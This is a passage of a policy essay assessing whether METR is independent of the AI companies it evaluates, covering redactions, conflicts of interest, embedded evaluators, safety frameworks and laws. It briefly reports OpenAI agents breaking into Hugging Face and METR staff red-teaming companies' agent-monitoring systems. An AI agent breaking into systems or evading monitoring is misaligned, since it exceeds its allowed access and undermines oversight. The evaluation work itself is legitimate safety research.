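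METR also set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is good editing. It creates bias if equally weak claims that flatter the company stay in, and METR didn't say whether it treated those the same way. The lack of comparisons between companies is probably a bigger loss. Legislators and customers would want to know which of the four companies monitored its agents least carefully, and the company that came last would have a strong reason to improve.

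METR stood by its conclusions despite all this. A reader commented under the post, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That is a fair description of the pilot, but METR was open about the arrangement, so readers can give the report less weight.

### The November redactions

In the November assessment, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of the best evidence for them. The agreement let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, though some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

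Readers therefore knew roughly what was missing but couldn't check METR's reasoning. Checking it matters more than usual here because another analyst might have drawn a different conclusion from the same records. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". People who worry about fast AI progress have reason to accept this, because detailed evidence of how a company sped up its research could help rivals do the same. But the information is also commercially valuable, and outsiders can't tell how much the redactions were meant to protect the public rather than Anthropic's lead.

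An evaluator can help readers by saying whether a company's redactions are reasonable. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, METR (2025) found that the redactions were justified on balance by the reasons Anthropic had given publicly, and that the public version marked them accurately. This gave readers an opinion other than Anthropic's, though they still had to trust METR.

Six weeks before the November assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, proposed in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists would have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they could make the difficult scientific judgments themselves. Cotra thought this would also make it much harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators, because outsiders could see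 who had done a poor job.

Cotra accepted that evaluators would have to allow some redactions and cited a METR investigation from August as an example of good practice. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR published an account of the agents' behavior with an appendix on its methods. METR withheld its prompts and code, but Cotra believed a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as Cotra could. The November assessment fell well short of that standard, mainly because of what Anthropic removed.

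Anthropic let METR publish some embarrassing material. METR quoted from the private version of the August risk report, which showed that the company had been less sure about its speedup than its public statement implied. Brinsa calls that gap "the story". Anthropic could presumably have removed the quoted passages under the terms of the assessment, since they were not public. This is good evidence that it didn't use its redaction right simply to avoid criticism.

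### Gyges's case against METR

The best-known attack on METR's independence, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), appeared on September 16, a few days after Amodei promised to give evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic. Gyges says flatly that it is not, citing METR's ties to AI companies, its size, its resources and its lack of power.

METR had already disclosed the social ties, saying in a passage Gyges quotes that some staff had "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if held to the legal standard of independence for accountants. The disclosure doesn't establish that the ties changed any finding. But friendship can affect a report without anyone intending it, so a lack of known examples isn't very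 reassuring.

Gyges says METR has told the press it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR's website lists 27 technical staff and six operations staff, besides its leadership and policy teams, so the figure is about right. Gyges guesses only "a tiny fraction" work directly on evaluations. That seems too low given how many are technical staff, though some of them do other research.

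The November assessment gives a better idea of what so few people can do. It took about six person-months to study one question about Anthropic in depth. Amodei's phrase about verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments" suggests monitoring everything the company does, which would take far more work.

METR's free model access comes as tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models, so the companies are giving METR their main product. Gyges estimates that METR's tokens would be worth many millions of dollars. METR couldn't spend them on salaries, and an evaluator has to run the models it evaluates. The concern is stronger for METR's other research and engineering, which also uses the free access and would become more expensive if a company withdrew the access.

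The funding links are harder to assess. Gyges points to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit AI work whose main donors, according to the article, have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR emerged. Gyges says METR recently received $10 million through a Coefficient-funded program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects everyone understood the money would go to METR, but admits having no proof.

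METR's website names many donors, including the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts. The list doesn't name Coefficient or RAND, but it ends with "many others", so they may still be donors. METR refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of leading AI companies. METR's *Updates* reports that the organization raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. That much money should make it easier for METR to turn down any single donor and to hire more people.

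Gyges's most convincing point is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and METR's staff know it. Gyges ranks this point last and considers the conflicts of interest most serious, but even a completely independent evaluator would have the same problem if it had no right to continued access. METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report supports this point, because it shows that the need for good relationships affected what METR wrote.

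### Do the conflict-of-interest rules catch these problems?

METR promises in its conflict-of-interest policy to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the top companies. METR replied that it takes no funding from those companies. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at the leading developers are well suited to judge their models.

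That defense has some merit, because an evaluator who has never trained a large model could easily miss a misleading answer from people who train them every day. But the usefulness of such experience is a reason to disclose it thoroughly.

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has written two critical essays on evaluators' independence, thinks current disclosure is too weak. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, publishes a standard called AEF-1 that METR has used in its reports. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that the standard's employment question covers only evaluators' current work for the company or a direct competitor. The scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous four years as relevant.

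One of METR's evaluators on the November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No". That answer was correct, and METR went beyond the question by reporting the talks in its process disclosures, where Bak-Coleman learned of them. But someone hoping to join a company has a reason not to upset it, so it would have been safer to keep that person off the team.

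A METR researcher who had recently worked at OpenAI contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't disclose this. METR (2026) says its confidentiality policy covers its funding and its relationships with AI companies, with levels ranging from public to tightly restricted. Some of the information outsiders would need to check METR's independence may therefore be confidential.

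The redactions make these conflicts matter more. When a company removes most of the key evidence, readers can't fully check the findings themselves and have to rely on the judgment of an evaluator who may know people at the company or hope to work there.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The report adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

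Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about how its models are built. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they covered.

These terms are better than the ones METR reported for the November assessment, which let Anthropic redact "any non-public information". METR had begun that work in August, so the older terms may have carried over. The new terms will help only if Anthropic interprets the categories narrowly. Details of how a company improves its models so quickly could easily count as information about how it builds them, so the new terms might have allowed many of the November redactions too.

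Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because if a warning about a model comes out a month after its release, customers are already using the model and the company has much more to lose by withdrawing it.

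Using several evaluators makes it harder for one friendly organization to set the public record, provided that they don't all share the same ties. OpenAI's other three assessors have somewhat different financial interests from METR's:

- In Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, the nonprofit discloses that 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations.
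- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 would require it to disclose the stake, if Anthropic still holds one, but wouldn't bar it from assessing Anthropic's rival.
- In Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the organization argues that evaluators deserve fair pay for their work.

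Most auditors are paid, so payment isn't necessarily corrupting, but it matters who pays them. Nobody has set up a common pool to pay AI evaluators like the one that paid auditors in the Gujarat trial.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls for embedded evaluators to have full editorial control and opposes any payment that depends on their findings. Neither company's terms fully meet the first condition, because both keep a right to redact. The second condition doesn't cover the chance of being invited back, which matters a great deal to an evaluator even if it isn't in any contract.

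### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic compared its arrangement to regulators' practice of placing examiners inside the largest banks. Amodei had made a similar comparison in September. It fairly describes where the evaluators sit and how much they can see, but it describes their power poorly.

Bank examiners in the United States work for the government and have a legal right to see a bank's records and question its officers. The bank can't send them away for reaching conclusions it dislikes. If they find something dangerous, their agency can order the bank to change its practices, fine it or remove its executives. Examiners can also refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, who can seek prison sentences in court, so Gyges is not quite right that regulators themselves send bankers to prison. METR has none of these powers. If Anthropic ignores its advice, METR can publish a report or leave.

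In one respect, METR is freer to speak than American bank examiners, whose reports are generally confidential. But examiners can get problems fixed privately, so their system can work with little publicity. METR depends on publicity to pressure companies, so a redaction weakens its influence much more than it would weaken an examiner's.

Gyges accuses Amodei of making the comparison in bad faith to sabotage real regulation. The article offers no direct evidence of that motive. Anthropic also later said publicly that it could require redactions, which a company trying to pass METR off as a regulator might have preferred to leave vague. But an official who took the comparison literally would greatly overestimate METR's authority. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' voluntary efforts at transparency were good but depended only on "their goodwill". A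 law requiring companies to admit evaluators would make the comparison much more accurate.

### How much METR's public criticism proves

METR depends on AI companies for access, but it has often criticized them. In May 2026 it found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish that the risk from automated research was very low. In November it wrote that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

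METR has also tested the companies' internal defenses. In March, it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported similar results at OpenAI, where one of its employees had worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. In September, METR's president testified in writing to the U.S. Senate about the Hugging Face break-in and risky behavior by AI agents across the industry.

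This record is hard to reconcile with the claim that METR merely flatters its hosts. So far, METR has also not visibly lost access because of its critical reports. Anthropic gave it closer access in October, five months after METR found serious gaps in the company's reasoning, and OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor three months after the Hugging Face investigation.

But most of these findings were fairly easy for the companies to accept. A company can fix a flaw in its monitoring and thank the person who found it. When METR criticized Anthropic's reasoning in 2025 and 2026, it agreed that the overall risk was low, so its criticisms gave the company no immediate reason to stop using a model. Even the November finding may have appealed somewhat to Anthropic, because investors deciding whether to buy its shares could see an independent estimate that its models were improving twice as fast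 as before as very good news.

A much harder test would be whether an evaluator could publish, over a company's objection, a report concluding that the company should stop using its best model. METR hasn't published such a report about any of the companies that give it access, possibly because it hasn't reached that conclusion. Nothing in the public record suggests that a company blocked one. Under the October terms, Anthropic couldn't veto such a report, but it could still remove some of the supporting evidence and end METR's access afterward.

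## Have evaluations produced norms, laws and shared knowledge that restrain companies?

METR can't make a company do anything, so defenders of evaluations point mainly to the tests' indirect effects rather than to releases METR has stopped. They expect the tests to change what companies consider normal, give lawmakers something workable to put into law, and show everyone how fast AI is improving. Evaluators have had some influence in all these ways, but the resulting duties so far are mostly to test and disclose, and very few require companies to hold back a dangerous model.

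### How testing and frameworks spread

In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would test models before release, partly with outside experts. That September Anthropic published the first safety framework, and a week later METR, then still ARC Evals, explained the basic parts of such policies and why it found them promising. The British government asked other developers for similar policies before its AI summit in November. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and more joined later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had kept the promise and six that hadn't, including Mistral and Zhipu.

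Dario Amodei argues that good practices spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that Anthropic's strategy leads rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as better safety.

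Competition for staff probably isn't the main reason frameworks spread, though. Governments asked for them, and companies such as Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates hardly compete with Anthropic for researchers.

Companies soon broke the new norms. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, though it had promised in its draft framework to share evaluation results. It didn't publish the card until August.

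The draft had also set specific capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded them. The final framework, published the month after Grok 4's release, omitted those thresholds. The cover hypothesis predicts this, although the case concerns hacking rather than autonomy and xAI had never finalized the draft.

Sixty British members of Parliament signed an open letter that August accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Nobody could have made that complaint in 2022, so the norm did exist, but Google faced no penalty. By September 2026, companies more commonly admitted to holding back. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day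 that pacing progress sometimes meant not training a model. The article doesn't connect the halt or Altman's remark to an autonomy evaluation.

### What the frameworks promise

Working at the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria under four equally weighted headings, which cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyzes them and sets limits, what safeguards it promises, and who makes and checks decisions. A framework scored 0 percent on a criterion it didn't mention and 100 percent on one it met to the highest possible standard. Wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others reviewed all 780 scores.

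| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and limits | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
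| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 39% | 75% |

The scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately high, based on nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their practices. The last row is a fairer comparison. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

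That gap is a problem for the Race to the Top. Companies copied the idea of having a framework but not the strongest parts of one another's frameworks. For example, Anthropic scored 75 percent for having an executive responsible for risk, while no other company scored above 25 percent and most scored zero.

Most frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like pausing development. Several measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have released, so the whole industry could loosen its standards without any company breaking its policy.

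The promises are especially weak on autonomy. Most companies describe open research questions where they should describe safeguards against losing control of a model. Cohere leaves out autonomy and self-replication because it says studies of their likelihood are methodologically immature. At least one company has therefore used the weakness of autonomy research as a reason not to track the danger, which is the opposite of what evaluators intended.

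The study scores what a company wrote, so a company could do well even if its thresholds were too high to catch anything. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score applies to its May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced. Despite these limits, the evidence fits well with the study's conclusion that frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

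### What the laws require

Companies' vague promises matter less if a law adds firm duties. The existing rules and the main proposals differ most in what happens after a bad evaluation result.

| Rule or proposal | Testing | Outside evaluators | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Signatories test for four dangers, including loss of control | Signatories must use them, with exceptions | The company must not proceed until it judges the risk acceptable |
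| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments | They must disclose how far they used outsiders, but may use none | The company must follow its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Close to California's | Close to California's | Close to California's, with faster reporting of incidents |
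| White House accord, September 2026 | Companies monitor capabilities and alignment | An outsider checks whether internal controls work | A board committee makes sure the company fixes problems |
| Amodei's proposals, November 2026 | Government or licensed testers examine each frontier model | Evaluators work inside the company | Authorities can block a release or internal training |

The European rules come closest to a duty to withhold a model. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Each signatory sets its own standard of acceptable risk, which could be lenient enough to allow almost any release. But the act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself and, if it finds a serious danger, require the company to restrict or withdraw it. Companies can't opt out of that requirement. The Commission gained its enforcement powers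 only in August 2026, so there is little record of how it uses them.

The code is less clear about how much access evaluators should have to models. It calls for "appropriate" access, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the code for not saying what this means in practice. The paper proposes three levels of access, ranging from only sending the model questions and reading its answers to examining its internal workings and retraining it. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week's access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in September 2025, two months after the code appeared.

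California's law is only as strong as the framework a company writes for itself, and Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is tiny compared with the cost of a delay. Suppose a company has $20 billion in annual sales and a new model would bring in $2 billion a year. A $1 million fine would equal less than five hours of the model's sales. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide sales, which here would be $600 million, or nearly 16 weeks of the model's sales. A lawsuit would also hurt a company's reputation, but the Californian fine alone wouldn't persuade a company to hold back a valuable model.

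Two American states came close to banning the release of dangerous AI models, but both ended up requiring disclosure instead. California's SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the RAISE Act in 2025, but amendments negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul removed it.

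### Did evaluators shape the text?

METR has tried to shape government rules for AI companies. It commented on federal accountability policy in 2023, on two sets of draft government guidance in 2024, on a proposed reporting rule in October 2024 and on the White House's AI plan in 2025. These submissions record METR's recommendations but don't establish whether officials adopted them, and the reporting rule never became final.

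The laws are better evidence. In January 2025 METR argued that testing before release misses the dangers of internal use. SB 53, signed that September, requires frameworks to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Others had made the same argument, so this doesn't prove that METR caused the provision. But the law also requires companies to publish and follow a safety framework, which depends on someone having invented such frameworks, and METR helped invent them.

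Defenders make the broader claim that evaluators make laws easier to introduce. One reply to Gabriel Alfour's essay argued that when evaluators already exist, a law only has to make voluntary cooperation compulsory. This is a good reason to fund evaluators before the law arrives, and it partly answers the worry that evaluation crowds out lawmaking.

However, in 2026, three years after METR's first pilots, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* concluded that most of what would make OpenAI's proposed federal regime work "has yet to be built". The proposal described in detail how federal law would override state laws, but gave much less detail on how to measure models, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessing.

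### The White House accord and Amodei's proposals

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on frontier models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no legal requirement, and Rugaber and colleagues note that companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

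Defenders can see the accord as a success of a kind, because a president hostile to AI regulation put his name to outside scrutiny. It also says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. But Trump used the accord as an argument against rules, too. He called it "morally binding", praised the companies' "self-policing" and promised the same day never to stifle the technology. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

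This is some of the clearest evidence that voluntary checks can serve as an argument against regulation. It is limited, because Trump opposed new rules long before the accord and cited no finding about any model. The accord probably gave him a better argument for a position he already held.

Anthropic had long supported transparency laws, but in June 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an aircraft design before an airline can fly it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) links his call to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Amodei expected biological and autonomy risks to follow. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, Anthropic's detailed plan would require qualified outsiders to test models for loss of control and automated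 research as well as for hacking and biological weapons. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model.

Amodei's November proposals go further. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that government or licensed testers could stop internal training, and that capability thresholds would block models whose safety and security hadn't kept up. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to be liable for harm even if they comply with the rules.

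A law like that would give autonomy evaluations the power they have lacked and address a weakness of voluntary action. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) presents the difference as a sign of investor pressure to keep pace with rivals. But these are one executive's proposals so far, and Congress hasn't passed any of them.

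### The precedent of drug regulation

Amodei also compares AI to drugs, and the history of drug regulation gives defenders of evaluations some support. In 1905 the American Medical Association began examining medicines and publishing a list of those it accepted. Manufacturers took part voluntarily. A federal law of 1906 banned false labels and adulterated drugs but didn't require anyone to test a drug before selling it.

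In 1937 a company in Tennessee dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold the mixture without testing its safety. The mixture killed more than 100 people. The American Medical Association's laboratory identified the poison, but the company hadn't needed the association's approval to sell the drug. Federal inspectors could seize it only because the label said "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. In 1938 Congress passed a law that made companies test new drugs for safety and send the government the results. They could sell a drug after 60 days unless officials objected. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked and to get the government's approval before selling it.

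Testing came before the modern approval system, as defenders of AI evaluation would hope, but the first law to require testing also let officials block a sale. SB 53 is closer to the 1906 law because it punishes false statements and broken promises but lets the company decide what to sell.

Voluntary testing also didn't persuade Congress to act. It helped investigators find the poison and showed that testing was practical, but the deaths created the demand for a law, 32 years after the association began its work. AI developers may not give lawmakers that much time. An AI system that escapes control could also do damage that no later law would repair, whereas a poisonous medicine harms the people who take it.

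Something similar may be happening with AI on a smaller scale. The attack on Hugging Face, rather than a worrying time-horizon result, led to METR's Senate testimony and helped prompt the state lawmakers' call for a verified agreement. Evaluators were useful because they could explain what had happened.

### Who uses the time-horizon graph?

METR's best-known contribution to shared knowledge is its graph of time horizons. According to a New York Times article, technology optimists used it to argue that human-level AI was close, while people worried about safety used it to argue that disaster was close. A writer at The Atlantic treated it as evidence that the AI boom wasn't a bubble. In January 2026, two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote that if there was "one exponential curve to bet on", it was the performance of agents on long tasks. They used METR's data to predict that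 agents would reliably do a full day of expert work by 2028.

A researcher who had written one of METR's test tasks argued in a 2026 LessWrong essay that METR's graph helps investors and AI companies more than the public, because investors can act on it and most people can already see roughly what AI can do. The researcher also compared the graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Moore's law became a target because chipmakers expected to lose customers if they fell behind it. If AI companies treat METR's graph as a target too, measuring progress also speeds it up.

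A commenter objected that METR published the graph in March 2025, so it can't have influenced the earlier models that already lay on the trend. That is correct, so the graph didn't create the trend, but it may have had an effect since. Companies also choose how much to spend on scaling, even if regularities in how models improve with scale resemble laws of physics, as the commenter thought.

The essay has better evidence that the time-horizon graph drew attention than that it influenced decisions. An investor's blog post doesn't show that the graph affected an investment, and AI companies could already show investors fast-growing revenue. Chipmakers also had a shared industry roadmap that set out what suppliers needed to deliver and when, and there is nothing comparable for the time horizon. The graph probably led to some investment and raised ambitions slightly, but not enough to explain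 much of the pace of AI development.

The researcher thinks METR's work on testing whether people can follow a model's reasoning is much more useful than its time horizon measurements, which don't imply that a developer should do anything differently. The reasoning tests imply a goal, because a developer can improve its score only by making the model easier to monitor.

The graph has also reached the US government, at least indirectly, but without any visible effect on policy. The forecast *AI 2027* drew on it, and Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read the forecast. When an interviewer asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China wouldn't pause.

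Other officials have drawn on evaluations more directly, but hardly ever on autonomy findings. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, his main complaint was that it covered only the largest models. He also insisted that rules rest on evidence, and pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute's work on guidance. The experts he then asked for advice recommended more transparency in 2025, citing companies' own test results, which were mostly warnings about biological weapons. Their report helped shape SB 53. Officials have used evaluation work to argue both for and against regulation, but none is on record as opposing a rule because a model was below an autonomy threshold.

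### How much would have happened anyway?

Some pre-release testing would almost certainly exist without METR. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 for misuse before anyone had published a safety framework, and companies that sell software to banks and hospitals need to know how it fails. But autonomy risks such as self-replication and automated research were niche concerns in 2022, and few customers asked about them. Without the early evaluators, companies would probably have started testing for these risks a year or more later, and might have left them out of their first policies.

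Europe would probably have regulated general-purpose AI even without autonomy evaluations. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before METR's work began, and ChatGPT's success persuaded legislators to cover models like it. Evaluators deserve more credit for the details, such as the code's coverage of loss of control.

California is harder to judge. Senator Scott Wiener wanted a stronger law but settled for SB 53 after the governor vetoed SB 1047. Companies' existing frameworks made that compromise possible, because they could hardly object to a duty to keep promises they had already made. Without the frameworks, California might have had no law at all, or the legislature might have returned to a rule that could stop a release. Having no law seems more likely, given how hard companies fought SB 1047, but nobody can be confident.

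Somebody else would eventually have drawn a graph like METR's. Britain's AI Security Institute tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, and the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of progress. METR's assessment of Anthropic would have been much harder to replace, because without it investors and lawmakers would have known only what the company chose to publish.
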